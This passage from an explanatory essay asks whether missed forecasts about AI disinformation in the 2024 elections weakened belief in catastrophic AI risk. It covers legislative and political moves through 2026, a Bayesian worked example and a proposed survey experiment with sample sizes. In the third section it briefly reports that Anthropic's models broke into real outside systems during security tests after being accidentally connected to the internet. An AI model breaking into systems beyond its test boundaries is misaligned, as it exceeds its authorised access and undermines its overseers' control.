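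Governments have not treated the wider warnings as discredited. In early 2024, before most of that year's elections, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated but accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that the committee put disinformation among the more immediate risks. Two years later, the Lords debated superintelligence twice in one month. California, New York and Illinois all adopted their laws on the largest AI developers after the 2024 elections.

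By the autumn of 2026, politicians were talking more openly about losing control of AI. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, which has not passed. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always remain in control of AI, according to his office. A politician can make such a statement for many reasons, and it carries little political risk until somebody drafts a law. Still, it would be odd to make it if voters had come to regard the whole subject as a false alarm.

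### A loss of credibility that a poll would miss

Even if the failed forecasts did harm, other events could have kept up belief in the wider warnings and support for AI policy. AI systems became far more capable between 2024 and 2026, and the Genetic Literacy Project article describes safety groups that expect the speed of progress to make the public more receptive to them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, after a mistake connected them to the internet. An incident like that bears more directly on whether people can control AI than fake recordings do.

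The voter in the worked example shows how later news can hide the effect of a false alarm. The false alarm lowers his belief in catastrophe from 20% to 13%. He then hears about a security incident that he considers twice as likely if the catastrophe warning is right as if it is wrong, and his belief rises to about 24%. A pollster who interviewed him before the election and again after the incident would find him more worried, and might conclude that the failed forecast had done no harm. But without the false alarm, the same incident would have raised his belief from 20% to 33%.

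No study seems to have isolated the effect of the missed election forecasts on belief in catastrophic AI risk. An experiment could at least show whether such an effect is possible. One group would read an accurate account of the forecasts and the elections that followed, with the forecasts attributed to people who also warn of extinction. A second group would read the same account with the forecasts attributed to journalists, and a control group would read about something else. Everyone would then estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. If only the first group was more sceptical than the control group, the cause would be lost trust in the forecasters. If both groups were, the account had probably made AI in general seem less frightening.

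If people's estimates typically vary by about 25 percentage points, the researchers would also need roughly 220 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 13%. Detecting a fall from 20% to 18%, the result if the two skills overlap only a little, would take about 3,500 per group. With three groups, they would need around 10,500 people, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.
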